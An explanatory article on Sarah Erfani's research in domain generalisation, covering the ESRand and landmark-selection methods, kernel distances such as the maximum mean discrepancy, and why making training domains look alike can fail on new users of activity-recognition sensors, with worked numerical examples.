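# Sarah Erfani's work on domain generalisation and distribution shift

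## The problem: training on some sources and predicting on another

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from sources not used in training. *Robust Domain Generalisation by Enforcing Distribution Invariance*, which Sarah Erfani, Mahsa Baktashmotlagh and five colleagues presented at the 2016 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), proposes a method for it. The aim is to use labelled data from several sources, or domains, such as different people wearing motion sensors, to train a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each input, that also works for a person nobody has recorded yet. The method, Elliptical Summary Randomisation (ESRand), transforms the data so that the domains resemble one another and replaces individual data points with compact summaries. The researchers reported that it outperformed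 earlier methods on several activity-recognition datasets and required little computation.

Erfani is an associate professor at the University of Melbourne, and much of Erfani's research is about how learned models go wrong. In the publication list on the university's *Sarah Erfani* page, many of the entries up to 2016 concern anomaly detection, the search for odd readings among normal ones. Later entries cover adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model) and poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. R1SVM, a 2015 entry, used randomisation to make anomaly detection practical on large datasets, and ESRand applied randomisation to domain generalisation a year later.

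Erfani's 2016 abstract begins by stating that many conventional algorithms "generalise poorly if distribution bias exists in the datasets". In October 2025 the Australian Institute of Policy and Science (AIPS) gave Erfani a Young Tall Poppy award, a prize for early-career scientists who also engage the public. The University of Melbourne said the award was for "research on AI safety assurance". In a short profile, *A/Prof Sarah Erfani* (2025), AIPS calls AI systems "vulnerable to errors when confronted with novel situations or malicious interference". Erfani's own quoted remarks on awards are more general, so the papers are a better guide to Erfani's views on novel situations. ADM+S (2025), an Australian research centre on automated decision-making where Erfani is an investigator, quotes a wish to keep "pushing the boundaries of AI safety". A year earlier, Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S Associate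 Investigator Sarah Erfani receives Women in AI Award*, quoted Erfani on "fostering trust and confidence in AI systems".

### Distribution shift

The 2016 paper uses the term distribution bias for a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Most of the field now calls this distribution shift. Activity recognition provides an example. A phone's accelerometer records acceleration along three axes many times a second. Software cuts the record into short windows, and a classifier labels each window as walking, sitting, cycling and so on. Suppose eight volunteers supply the training data, all with the phone upright in a trouser pocket. Gravity then falls mostly on one axis, and walking appears as a regular bounce on top of it. If a ninth person puts the phone in the pocket sideways, gravity moves to a different axis, and the readings for walking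 no longer resemble those in the training set. If a tenth person keeps the phone upright but shuffles, the bounce is too weak to match the training data.

The same seven authors published a follow-up a year later, *From Shared Subspaces to Shared Landmarks* (Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2017). They list device type, placement, orientation and sampling frequency as causes of such differences. They also warn against simply collecting more data, because examples pooled from many sources may take up memory without improving the classifier if the new source still lies far from all of them. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models*, still describe generalisation across activity datasets as challenging because sensors, environments and users' behaviour vary.

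The joint distribution of an input X (here a window of sensor readings) and its label Y is the product P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either factor can change between domains. The marginal distribution P(X) is how often each input occurs, regardless of its label. The conditional distribution P(Y|X) is how likely each label is, given the input. Older volunteers may take more slow, shallow strides than students do, so P(X) differs between the groups. P(Y|X) can stay the same, because a slow, shallow stride is still walking. P(Y|X) changes when the same reading can come from different activities in different domains. For example, 150 steps a minute might be a jog for one person and a hurried walk for another.

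A change in P(X) alone can make a model less accurate, even though the right answer for every input stays the same. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) explain why in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. Most learning algorithms can only approximate the true relation between input and label, and the approximation depends on where the training data lie. For example, a straight line fitted to points on a gentle curve matches the curve well over the range of those points and badly further out.

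The two standard ways to set up the task differ in what data are available during training. Domain adaptation uses some data from the target domain, usually without labels, while domain generalisation uses none. In *Scatter Component Analysis*, Ghifary, Balduzzi and colleagues (2015) call this the only difference between the two frameworks. Adaptation produces a model for one particular target, so the engineer has to wait for data from each new person or device and then train again. Generalisation produces one model for every target, but the method can rely only on what the source domains have in common.

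### A distance between two domains

Making domains alike requires a measure of how much they differ. The simplest is the difference between their means. If one device gives the readings 1 and 3 and another gives 3 and 5, the means are 2 and 4, so the difference is 2. But this measure can miss differences in spread. If one device gives 0 and 4 and another gives 2 and 2, both means are 2 and the difference is zero, even though the first signal varies and the second is constant.

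The solution is to average more than the raw reading. The mean of the squares, for instance, is 8 for the swinging signal and 4 for the flat one. In general, one maps each reading x to a list of features φ(x), which may be infinitely long, and compares the average features of the two domains. A kernel makes this practical. It is a function k(x, x′) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), a measure of how similar the two points are, without computing the features themselves. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) defines k as a kernel if the matrix of its values over any finite set of points is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Every such function has a corresponding feature map. For single numbers, the linear kernel is xx′, and its only feature is the reading itself. The Gaussian kernel, in the form that Erfani and colleagues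 used in 2017, is exp(−(x − x′)²/σ). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average features of two distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in expected value that any function in the kernel's space can show between the two distributions, among functions of size at most one. The two descriptions give the same number, and its square needs only kernel values:

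$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Z)]$$

X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The table shows the results for the toy readings, with σ = 4 for the Gaussian kernel. Each pair of readings is treated as a complete distribution in which both values are equally likely.

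| Kernel | Readings compared | Within first | Within second | Across | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | {1, 3} and {3, 5} | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Linear | {0, 4} and {2, 2} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaussian | {0, 4} and {2, 2} | 0.509 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.773 |

With the linear kernel, the MMD is the distance between the means, which is 2 (the square root of 4) in the first row and zero in the second. The Gaussian kernel separates the swinging signal from the flat one. It is a characteristic kernel, and *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes that for such kernels the MMD is a true metric, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

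That guarantee applies to complete distributions, but in practice one has only samples and must choose a bandwidth. With σ = 400 instead of 4, the MMD² in the last row drops to about 0.0003, too small to distinguish from the noise of any real sensor. A common default bases the bandwidth on the median distance between pairs of observations. The formula also contains no labels, so it measures differences in P(X) but not in P(Y|X). A method that only reduces the MMD must therefore assume something about the labels.

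### The field in 2016

Erfani and colleagues credit the idea of domain generalisation to Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2011 paper, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. The paper's motivating example is the analysis of blood samples with a flow cytometer, which measures physical and chemical attributes of each cell. Before a diagnosis, experts must mark the cells of the relevant type, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on scatter plots by hand, and a laboratory may see dozens of cases a day. Each patient is a domain because the distribution of cells varies between patients for biological and technical reasons, though lymphocytes keep certain tendencies in everybody.

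Blanchard and colleagues left the data unchanged and gave the classifier a second input. Their predictor receives both the cell to be labelled and the whole unlabelled sample from that patient. A kernel between samples lets it rely more on the training patients whose cells are distributed most like the new patient's. The predictor therefore uses the new patient's data at prediction time, but it doesn't need retraining. This design allows P(Y|X) to differ between patients. It can match the best possible classifier for each patient if P(X) determines P(Y|X), meaning that the distribution of a patient's cells determines how to label them.

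The experiment was small, with samples from 35 patients. The authors trained on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested on the other 25. Their method mislabelled 2.29 per cent of the test cells. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes, mislabelled 2.32 per cent when trained on the pooled cells without regard to which patient they came from. The authors offered this as a proof of concept, and a gap of 0.03 percentage points hardly supports a stronger claim.

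Muandet and colleagues took the route that ESRand would follow, which is to change the data until the domains look alike. Their algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), looks for a projection of the data onto a few dimensions that satisfies two demands at once. The first is that the domains should lie close together after projection. As a measure they use the distributional variance, the average squared distance of each domain's mean features μᵢ from the overall mean μ̄ of the N domains:

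$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mu_i-\bar{\mu}\rVert^2$$

For two domains, this equals a quarter of the squared MMD. Minimising the distributional variance alone has a useless solution, since a projection that sends every point to zero makes all domains identical. DICA therefore also requires the projection to keep whatever in the input bears on the label, so that the original input adds no information about Y once the projected input is known. It combines the two requirements in a fraction, with the information about the label on top and the distributional variance below, alongside a penalty on complicated projections. Maximising the fraction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard computation in linear algebra, and the leading eigenvectors give the projection. The method assumes that P(Y|X) is stable across domains or varies smoothly with P(X).

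Muandet and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new domains. The bound loosens as distributional variance grows, which supports the half of the design that reduces this variance. They expect the other half, which preserves the relation between input and label, to lower training error, but say that a rigorous demonstration "has yet to be found".

DICA's measured gains were modest. On cytometry data from 30 patients, with one patient left out at a time, DICA raised the accuracy of a pooled SVM from 92.03 to 92.72 per cent, but the reported spread was six to eight points. The gain was larger with the predictor of Blanchard and colleagues, which reached 94.80 per cent with DICA and 93.19 without it. DICA also needed a fair amount of data. In a separate test with 10 training patients and 100 cells from each, the pooled SVM did slightly better on the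 raw measurements than on DICA's projection. On voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, DICA consistently beat the alternatives, but the differences were not statistically significant.

DICA also scales badly. It starts from a kernel matrix, which has one entry for every pair of training points across all domains, so doubling the data quadruples the matrix's size. The eigenvalue problem is the same size, and standard solvers need time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. Even after training, each new input requires a kernel value with every training point. For 10 patients with 1,000 cells each, the matrix has 100 million entries and fits in 0.8 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Sensors produce far more data. One of the activity datasets in the 2017 paper covers 19 activities by 8 people, and Erfani and colleagues reduced it to 1,000 samples per person and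 activity. That still leaves 152,000 points, and a full kernel matrix for them would have 23 billion entries and take up about 185 gigabytes. Erfani and colleagues designed ESRand to avoid these time and memory demands, using random features to approximate the kernel quickly and ellipsoidal summaries to leave far fewer points to process.

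## How ESRand works: random features and ellipsoidal summaries

ESRand moves the readings from all source domains into one shared space, replaces them there with ellipsoidal summaries, and trains a classifier on the result. In the 2016 abstract, Erfani and colleagues write that the method "learns a domain interdependent projection to a latent subspace". A latent subspace is a space of computed features, usually with fewer dimensions than the raw data. The projection is meant to reduce the differences between domains while maintaining what they call the functional relationship. If that phrase means P(Y|X), as it does in their 2017 paper, ESRand's projection has the same two aims as the DICA algorithm of Muandet and colleagues.

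It is less clear how ESRand finds the projection. The 2016 abstract presents it as learned, but in 2017 the same researchers described ESRand as combining "random projection with elliptical data summarisation", and a random projection is not learned. Both descriptions would be accurate if ESRand first computes random features, in place of a kernel, to reduce computation, and then learns a projection of those features. This is an inference from two short descriptions, but it would explain why ESRand needs little computation, because the size of DICA's eigenvalue problem would depend on the number of random features instead of the number of training points. With 1,000 features, the matrix would have a million entries regardless of the number of sensor readings.

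### Random features

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way to avoid the full kernel matrix: compute a short list of features z(x) for each point, such that the ordinary inner product of two lists approximates the kernel. The list consists of cosines:

$$z(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{h}}\,\big[\cos(r_1^\top x+b_1),\ \ldots,\ \cos(r_h^\top x+b_h)\big]$$

Here h is the number of features. Each b is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Each r is a random vector with as many entries as x, drawn from a distribution determined by the kernel's Fourier transform. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), this is a normal distribution in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 2/σ. Each feature is a wave across the input space, with r setting its direction and frequency and b its offset. A small bandwidth σ produces high-frequency waves, which separate points close together. The draws don't depend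 on the data, so the same waves work for every source, including a person whose recordings arrive after training.

A school identity for the product of two cosines explains why the inner product works:

$$2\cos(r^\top x+b)\cos(r^\top x'+b)=\cos\!\big(r^\top(x-x')\big)+\cos\!\big(r^\top(x+x')+2b\big)$$

Averaged over b, the last term vanishes, because a cosine averages to zero over complete cycles. What remains depends only on the difference x − x′. Bochner's theorem covers the rest. It says that any continuous kernel that depends only on this difference, and equals 1 when the difference is zero, is the average of cos(rᵀ(x − x′)) over some probability distribution of r. For the normal distribution above, that average is the Gaussian kernel:

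$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\!\big(r^\top(x-x')\big)\big]=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inner product of z(x) and z(x′) is the mean of h such products, so it approaches the kernel as h grows. For the readings 0 and 2 with σ = 4, the kernel equals 0.368. A draw of r = 0.5 and b = 1 gives −0.45, and a draw of r = −0.3 and b = 4 gives 1.26. Single draws are too noisy to use alone, but the typical error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, from about 0.09 with 100 features to 0.009 with 10,000.

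Storing 1,000 random features for each of the 152,000 activity readings takes 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 185 gigabytes for the kernel matrix. Random features also make the MMD faster to compute. The distance between two domains' average z(x) approximates the MMD between them, so a single pass through the data replaces the comparison of all pairs.

Erfani had already used this technique to detect anomalies. Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2015), in *R1SVM*, applied it to the one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal data look like by separating them from the origin of the feature space. Any new point that falls on the origin's side of the boundary counts as an anomaly. With random features and a linear machine, training time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of records, n. For the quality of the approximation, the researchers cite a bound by Lopez-Paz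 and colleagues on the expected difference between the exact kernel matrix K and its approximation K̂:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat K-K\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{3n^2\log n}{h}}+\frac{2n\log n}{h}$$

The matrix K itself can have a norm as large as n. Dividing the bound by n leaves an error that depends only on (log n)/h, so the number of features needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to log n. Going from 2,000 records to 152,000 takes only about 1.6 times as many features.

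Erfani and colleagues tested R1SVM on eight datasets of about 2,000 records each. It trained roughly 200 to 530 times faster than the exact kernel method and 80 to 500 times faster than a deep autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input and treats badly reconstructed records as anomalies. On a detection score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, R1SVM matched the autoencoder on every dataset, at 0.97 to 0.99, while the exact method scored 0.84 to 0.97. The anomalies were uniform random noise, which is much easier to spot than a slightly faulty sensor, so the experiment is better evidence of speed than of accuracy.

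The number of features had little effect on R1SVM's accuracy, and the researchers recommend using few. They reason that an anomaly detector only has to model the overall distribution and needn't preserve distances between classes. A classifier does need to keep its classes apart, so ESRand may need more features than R1SVM.

### Ellipsoidal summaries

Once the data are in the shared space, ESRand replaces groups of points with ellipsoids. The general construction starts from a group's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The ellipsoid contains every point x for which

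$$(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\le r^2$$

where r is now a chosen radius, unrelated to the random vectors above. The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the centre relative to the group's own spread in that direction.

The four points (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2) have their centre at (1,1). In each direction the squared deviations sum to 4, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of points, gives a variance of 4/3. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the off-diagonal entries of Σ are zero. The point (4,1) lies 3 units to the right of the centre, so its score is 3² ÷ (4/3) = 6.75. The four original points score 1.5 each. For normally distributed data in two dimensions, r² = 5.99 encloses 95 per cent of the points, so (4,1) would fall outside. If the group had a horizontal variance of 12, the same point would score 0.75 and lie well inside.

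A summary in d dimensions consists of d numbers for the centre and d(d + 1)/2 for the symmetric covariance matrix. With 10 dimensions, that is 65 numbers, compared with 10,000 for 1,000 separate readings. If every combination of person and activity in the 152,000-point dataset had one ellipsoid, 152 summaries would replace all the readings. The saving shrinks as dimensions are added. With 1,000 dimensions, a summary of 1,000 readings takes up about half the space of the readings.

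The 2016 abstract does not describe how ESRand groups the points. In 2017 the researchers conceded that it needs a minimum number of samples for each source, which suggests that each ellipsoid covers data from only one source. A classifier would also need a label for each ellipsoid, and the simplest way to get one is to summarise each activity separately.

Labelled ellipsoids can be used for classification in at least two standard ways, though ESRand may not use either. One is to train an ordinary classifier on the centres alone. The other is to give a new reading the label of the ellipsoid with the lowest score, which takes spread into account. Suppose the four points above are walking, and jogging has its centre at (8,1) and a horizontal variance of 12. The point (4,1) is nearer to the walking centre, at 3 units against 4, but the second method labels it jogging because it scores 1.33 for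 jogging and 6.75 for walking.

According to the abstract, the summaries improve generalisation by "further removing" bias and noise. Much of the noise reduction comes from averaging. If a sensor's errors are independent between readings, the mean of 1,000 readings has about a thirtieth of the error of a single reading. The errors still widen the covariance, but they no longer push individual training points to the wrong side of a boundary.

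Bias is harder to remove this way. A phone that sits sideways in the pocket shifts all of its owner's readings together, so the centre of the ellipsoid shifts by the full amount, and only the projection can correct that. Summaries can keep the gait of a volunteer who recorded 10,000 windows of walking from dominating the training set, because that volunteer and another who recorded 100 may each contribute a single ellipsoid.

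An ellipsoid also discards the finer structure of its group. If someone walks either slowly or briskly, the centre falls at a pace in between that they rarely use. This matters less with many random features, because the centre is then a list of averages of different waves and retains much of the distribution's shape. A projection to a few dimensions can lose most of that shape.

Outliers are also a problem, because means and covariances average out many small errors well, but a single large error can distort them badly. Adding the point (11,1) to the four above moves the centre to (3,1) and raises the horizontal variance from 1.33 to 21. The score of (4,1) then drops from 6.75 to 0.05, so a clearly unusual point looks typical.

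Covariance matrices are still used to compare domains. *Variance Matters* (2025) lists the MMD and correlation alignment (CORAL) as widely used objectives for domain adaptation. CORAL matches the covariance matrices of the source and target data.

### Why each source needs d + 1 samples

In 2017 Erfani and colleagues called ESRand "reasonably efficient" and accurate but acknowledged that it needs at least d + 1 samples from each source, where d is the number of features in the projected space. The limit follows from the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ in the ellipsoid's formula. The covariance matrix comes from the deviations of the points from their mean:

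$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

These n deviations add up to zero, so each is determined by the others, and together they span at most n − 1 dimensions. Σ has an inverse only if they span all d dimensions, which requires n ≥ d + 1.

With only the points (0,0) and (2,2), for example, the deviations are (−1,−1) and (1,1), and all four entries of Σ equal 2. The determinant of Σ is zero, so the ellipse collapses into a line segment and the formula gives no score for a point off the line. Adding a third point off the line fixes this.

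A useful ellipsoid needs many more points than the minimum of d + 1. When a group has exactly d + 1 points and Σ has an inverse, every point has the same score, d²/(d + 1), wherever the points lie, so the ellipsoid can't separate typical members of the group from strays.

The limit also conflicts with the random features, which approximate the kernel better as their number grows. An ellipsoid fitted directly to 1,000 random features needs at least 1,001 readings, one more than the reduced activity dataset has for each person and activity. Projecting the features to fewer dimensions relaxes the requirement but discards information. Erfani and colleagues mention that collecting enough samples may not be feasible for images. The image data in their 2017 experiments have 4,096 features, so without reducing the number of features, each source would need 4,097 images for a single ellipsoid. A common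 remedy is to add a small constant to each variance, which guarantees that the covariance matrix has an inverse however few the samples, but Erfani and colleagues dropped the ellipsoids instead.

### From ellipsoids to landmarks

The 2017 method selects real training examples, called landmarks, that make the source domains resemble one another. Erfani and colleagues argue that only certain samples bridge the sources, and that a projection alone may not correct the shift between them and may leave noise and outliers behind.

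They express the choice as a problem of minimising the MMD. Let source p have n examples and source q have m. A variable αᵢ equals 1 if example i from source p is a landmark and 0 if it isn't, φ is the kernel's feature map, and W is a projection:

$$\min_{\alpha,W}\left\lVert\frac{1}{\sum_i\alpha_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i^p)W-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(x_j^q)W\right\rVert,\qquad \alpha_i\in\{0,1\}$$

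The first term is the average of the landmarks and the second is the average of the other source. A further condition, from work by Gong, Grauman and Sha on domain adaptation, uses the labels to keep the class proportions fixed. If a tenth of the readings from source p are cycling, a tenth of its landmarks must be cycling too. Otherwise the selection could make the two sources more alike by dropping an activity that is hard to match.

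The yes-or-no choices make the problem intractable, since 1,000 examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. Erfani and colleagues therefore replace αᵢ/Σα with a weight βᵢ that can take any value between 0 and 1, with all weights adding up to 1. An example can then count a little or a lot. But searching for W and the weights together is still a non-convex problem, in which an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. They avoid this by not optimising W at all. They compute random features instead, which leaves only the weights to find:

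$$\min_{\beta}\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,z(x_i^p)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}z(x_j^q)\right\rVert,\qquad 0\le\beta_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i\beta_i=1$$

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is the best solution overall. The 2017 formula for the random features omits the factor √(2/h), but the omission only rescales the distance and leaves the best weights unchanged. A threshold then turns the weights back into yes-or-no choices, and an ordinary classifier trains on the landmarks' random features. Erfani and colleagues used a linear SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example.

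Suppose source p has the readings 1, 3 and 8, and source q has 1 and 3. With equal weights, the averages are 4 and 2. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 on p's readings reproduce source q exactly, and the threshold then keeps 1 and 3 and drops 8. If the raw reading were the only feature, weights of 6/7, 0 and 1/7 would also match the average of 2, even though they keep the outlier. The cosine features rule this out because they also depend on how spread out the readings are. In larger problems the best weights are usually uneven, but the threshold makes no distinction between weights of 0.4 and 0.1 if both exceed it. The final landmarks may therefore match the other source less closely than the weighted examples did.

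The 2017 abstract describes combining subspace learning with landmark selection, but the practical algorithm uses a random subspace, so only the choice of examples brings the sources together. The method therefore differs from DICA more than the formula with W suggests, since DICA searches for directions in which the domains are similar.

Landmarks avoid the main weaknesses of ellipsoids. They require no inverse matrix, so there is no minimum of d + 1 samples, and the method can handle image features with thousands of dimensions. An outlier can receive a weight near zero, whereas in an ellipsoid it distorts the centre and the spread. Each landmark also keeps its own label. Erfani and colleagues write that they compare distributions with the MMD because modelling the distributions of their sensor and image data is "extremely difficult if not impossible" and an accurate model would need many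 parameters. Their earlier method models a distribution as an ellipsoid, with only a centre and a covariance matrix as parameters, so the same argument counts against it.

Selecting for similarity can also remove useful examples. If only one of eight volunteers shuffles, that volunteer's readings make the sources less alike, so those readings tend to receive low weights and fall below the threshold. The classifier then has few examples of shuffling to learn from, even though the next person to carry the phone may also shuffle.

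## When making the training domains alike is not enough

ESRand and the landmark method that followed it both rely on the inference that if a transformation makes the source domains look alike, a classifier trained on the transformed data will also work on a new domain. In 2017 Erfani and colleagues presented this as an intuition, writing that such a classifier "should perform equally well on the unseen data".

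The formula for a classifier's error shows what the inference requires. Let h(X) be the transformed input and f the classifier. In domain D, the error is

$$\mathrm{err}_D(f)=\sum_z P_D\big(h(X)=z\big)\,\Big[1-P_D\big(Y=f(z)\mid h(X)=z\big)\Big]$$

The classifier's error adds up, over all transformed inputs z, how often z occurs multiplied by how often the classifier mislabels it. If both quantities are the same in the target domain as in the sources, the error is the same too. Reducing the MMD between sources only makes the frequency of each z more similar across the sources. The correct label for the same z may still differ between domains, and the target's inputs may map to regions that contain no source inputs.

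### The inputs match but the labels do not

*Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two domains. The inputs are spread evenly around a circle, which has radius 2 in one domain and radius 3 in the other. Dividing each point by its distance from the centre moves both domains onto a circle of radius 1. Their distributions are then identical, so the MMD is zero. But the labels at each angle differ between the domains, so a classifier that is perfect on the first domain scores 0 per cent on the second.

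The transformation is part of the problem because it removes the radius, which showed which labelling rule applied. Before the transformation, a classifier trained on both circles could have labelled every point correctly. Afterwards, every angle has two conflicting labels, and if the domains are equally common, no classifier can label more than half of the points correctly. Invariance methods are designed to remove differences between domains like the radius.

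With real data the conflict is usually partial. Suppose a transformation sends windows with about 150 steps a minute to a single point z. In domain A, 90 per cent of the records at z are walking and the rest are jogging. In domain B, only 20 per cent are walking. If each domain supplies half of the records, the errors at z are:

| Label given at z | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
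| Walking in both domains | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Jogging in both domains | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Walking in A, jogging in B | 10% | 20% | 15% |

A classifier that uses only z must label both domains the same way, so it is wrong at least 45 per cent of the time. More data from A and B or a closer match between them won't lower that figure. To reduce the error to 15 per cent, the classifier needs some information about which domain a record came from.

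Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this situation in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. Posterior drift means that P(Y|X) varies so much between domains that the best classifier differs too. They compare the best shared classifier with the best one that also receives information about the domain. For each case, the margin is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. The gap between the two classifiers' error rates is at least the average margin over all cases, counting the margin as zero where the classifiers agree. In the example, they disagree only in domain B, where the margin is 60 points. Since B supplies half of the records, the bound is 30 points, which is exactly the difference between the error rates of 45 and 15 per cent.

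Their largest experimental gain came on a dataset of 59,235 sentences that 1,481 annotators had rated from very negative to very positive. Each annotator is a domain, and annotators often disagreed about the same sentence. A language model trained on the pooled ratings reached 49.1 per cent accuracy, and aligning the domains' covariances with CORAL gave 48.4. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5 per cent. On Amazon reviews, accuracy rose only from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent. The test reviewers there were all new, and the extra information was 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. The Amazon result is closer to the gain that could be achieved in a sensor system, because a new user supplies unlabelled readings and little else. The Amazon experiment also uses the design that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2011.

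### Aligning each class separately

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, cite the 2016 ESRand paper among methods that assume a stable P(Y|X), and they give a causal reason to doubt the assumption. If the input causes the label, the process that generates inputs is separate from the one that turns them into labels, so P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same. If the label causes the input, the two usually change together. In face recognition, for example, a person's identity determines what the camera records, and each viewpoint can count as a domain. By Bayes' theorem,

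$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

A new viewpoint changes P(X|Y), how each person looks, so it tends to change P(Y|X) too. In activity recognition, the label also causes the input, since walking produces the accelerometer readings. The assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same is therefore doubtful for the data on which Erfani and colleagues tested ESRand. The change may be harmless if different activities rarely produce similar readings, for example if a slow, shallow stride could only be walking.

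Li and colleagues align P(h(X)|Y) instead, so that walking in one domain resembles walking in another. For C classes and m sources, they minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_j^s-\bar\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where μⱼˢ is the mean feature vector of class j in source s, and μ̄ⱼ is the average of these means over the sources. This is DICA's distributional variance, computed within each class and then added up. Suppose that in one source a reading of 1 means walking and 3 means jogging, while in another source the meanings are reversed. The MMD between the sources is zero. With the reading itself as the only feature, though, the walking means are 1 and 3, which gives a variance of 1. Jogging gives another 1, so the total of 2 exposes the conflict.

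A class may have few examples in any one source, so the researchers add a term that compares whole domains after giving every class equal weight. They also favour transformations that keep classes apart. The method solves an eigenvalue problem built on a full kernel matrix, so it has the same difficulty scaling as DICA.

On each of two image collections, the method ranked first in nine of ten combinations of source and target domains. One of those 18 first places was a tie. The most informative comparison is with the scatter component analysis of Ghifary and colleagues, because it also keeps classes apart but matches only P(h(X)). The new method beat it in 19 of the 20 combinations, which suggests that aligning each class separately helped.

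Even aligning the classes perfectly is enough only if the target has the same class proportions, P(Y), as the training data. Suppose a certain reading occurs in 20 per cent of everyone's walking windows and 10 per cent of their cycling windows. For someone who divides their time equally between the two, two-thirds of the windows with that reading are walking. For someone who walks a tenth of the time, only 18 per cent are, so the best label changes to cycling. Li and colleagues argue that P(Y|h(X)) is usually not very sensitive to class proportions when h(X) is closely tied to the label. If the reading occurred in only 0.1 per cent of cycling windows, walking would account for 99.5 per cent of the windows with that reading in the first case and about 96 per cent in the second. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li et al., 2018) extended the approach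 to deep neural networks, on the condition that the target's classes are not severely unbalanced.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that no transformation can match both P(h(X)) and P(Y|h(X)) across domains unless P(Y) is the same in all of them. This follows because their product is the joint distribution of h(X) and Y, and summing it over h(X) gives P(Y).

Matching P(h(X)) when class proportions differ therefore forces some classification error. Suppose one person walks half the time and another a tenth of the time, and a transformation gives both the same distribution of inputs. Any classifier will then label the same share q of windows as walking for both people. Its error is at least |0.5 − q| for the first person and |q − 0.1| for the second, which averages to at least 20 per cent. This problem would hardly show up in two of the 2017 sensor datasets, because Erfani and colleagues took the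 first 1,000 samples of each activity from each user.

### How the 2017 objective uses labels

The methods in both of Erfani's papers are meant to preserve the relation between input and label, which would answer much of this criticism. In 2017 Erfani and colleagues also said their general objective was to reduce the bias between similar classes while keeping dissimilar classes apart. Li and colleagues built something close to this a year later.

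The 2017 formula pools all activities when it compares two sources, and it uses labels only in the constraint on class proportions. Erfani and colleagues include this constraint in the original yes-or-no problem but do not repeat it for the relaxed versions they solve, although they write that the algorithm uses label information. Even if the algorithm enforces the constraint, this only controls how common each activity is among one source's landmarks, and does not check whether the same reading indicates the same activity in another source.

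In the example of two sources with reversed meanings for 1 and 3, selecting both readings as landmarks makes the distance zero and keeps walking and jogging at half each. By the formula, this is a perfect solution, even though every reading means a different activity in each source.

The method does maintain P(Y|X) in a weaker sense. Each landmark keeps its label, and selection that depends only on the input doesn't change how likely each label is at that input. The method therefore preserves any relation the sources share, along with any disagreement between them. Applying the same comparison to each activity separately would be a small change and would reveal the conflict in the example.

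### New domains that differ in new ways

Suppose all eight volunteers carry the phone upright and differ only in pace. Removing the differences in pace makes them alike, but it doesn't help with a ninth person whose phone sits sideways. The direction of gravity is the same for all eight, so a method that looks for what the sources share will tend to keep it. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* uses the term "spurious invariant features" for features that are constant across all the seen domains but change in an unseen one. It proposes filtering them out by minimising conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain one quantity remains once another is known. Such coincidences are likely in small datasets. If nine people in ten carry their phones upright, there is a 43 per cent chance that eight randomly chosen volunteers all do.

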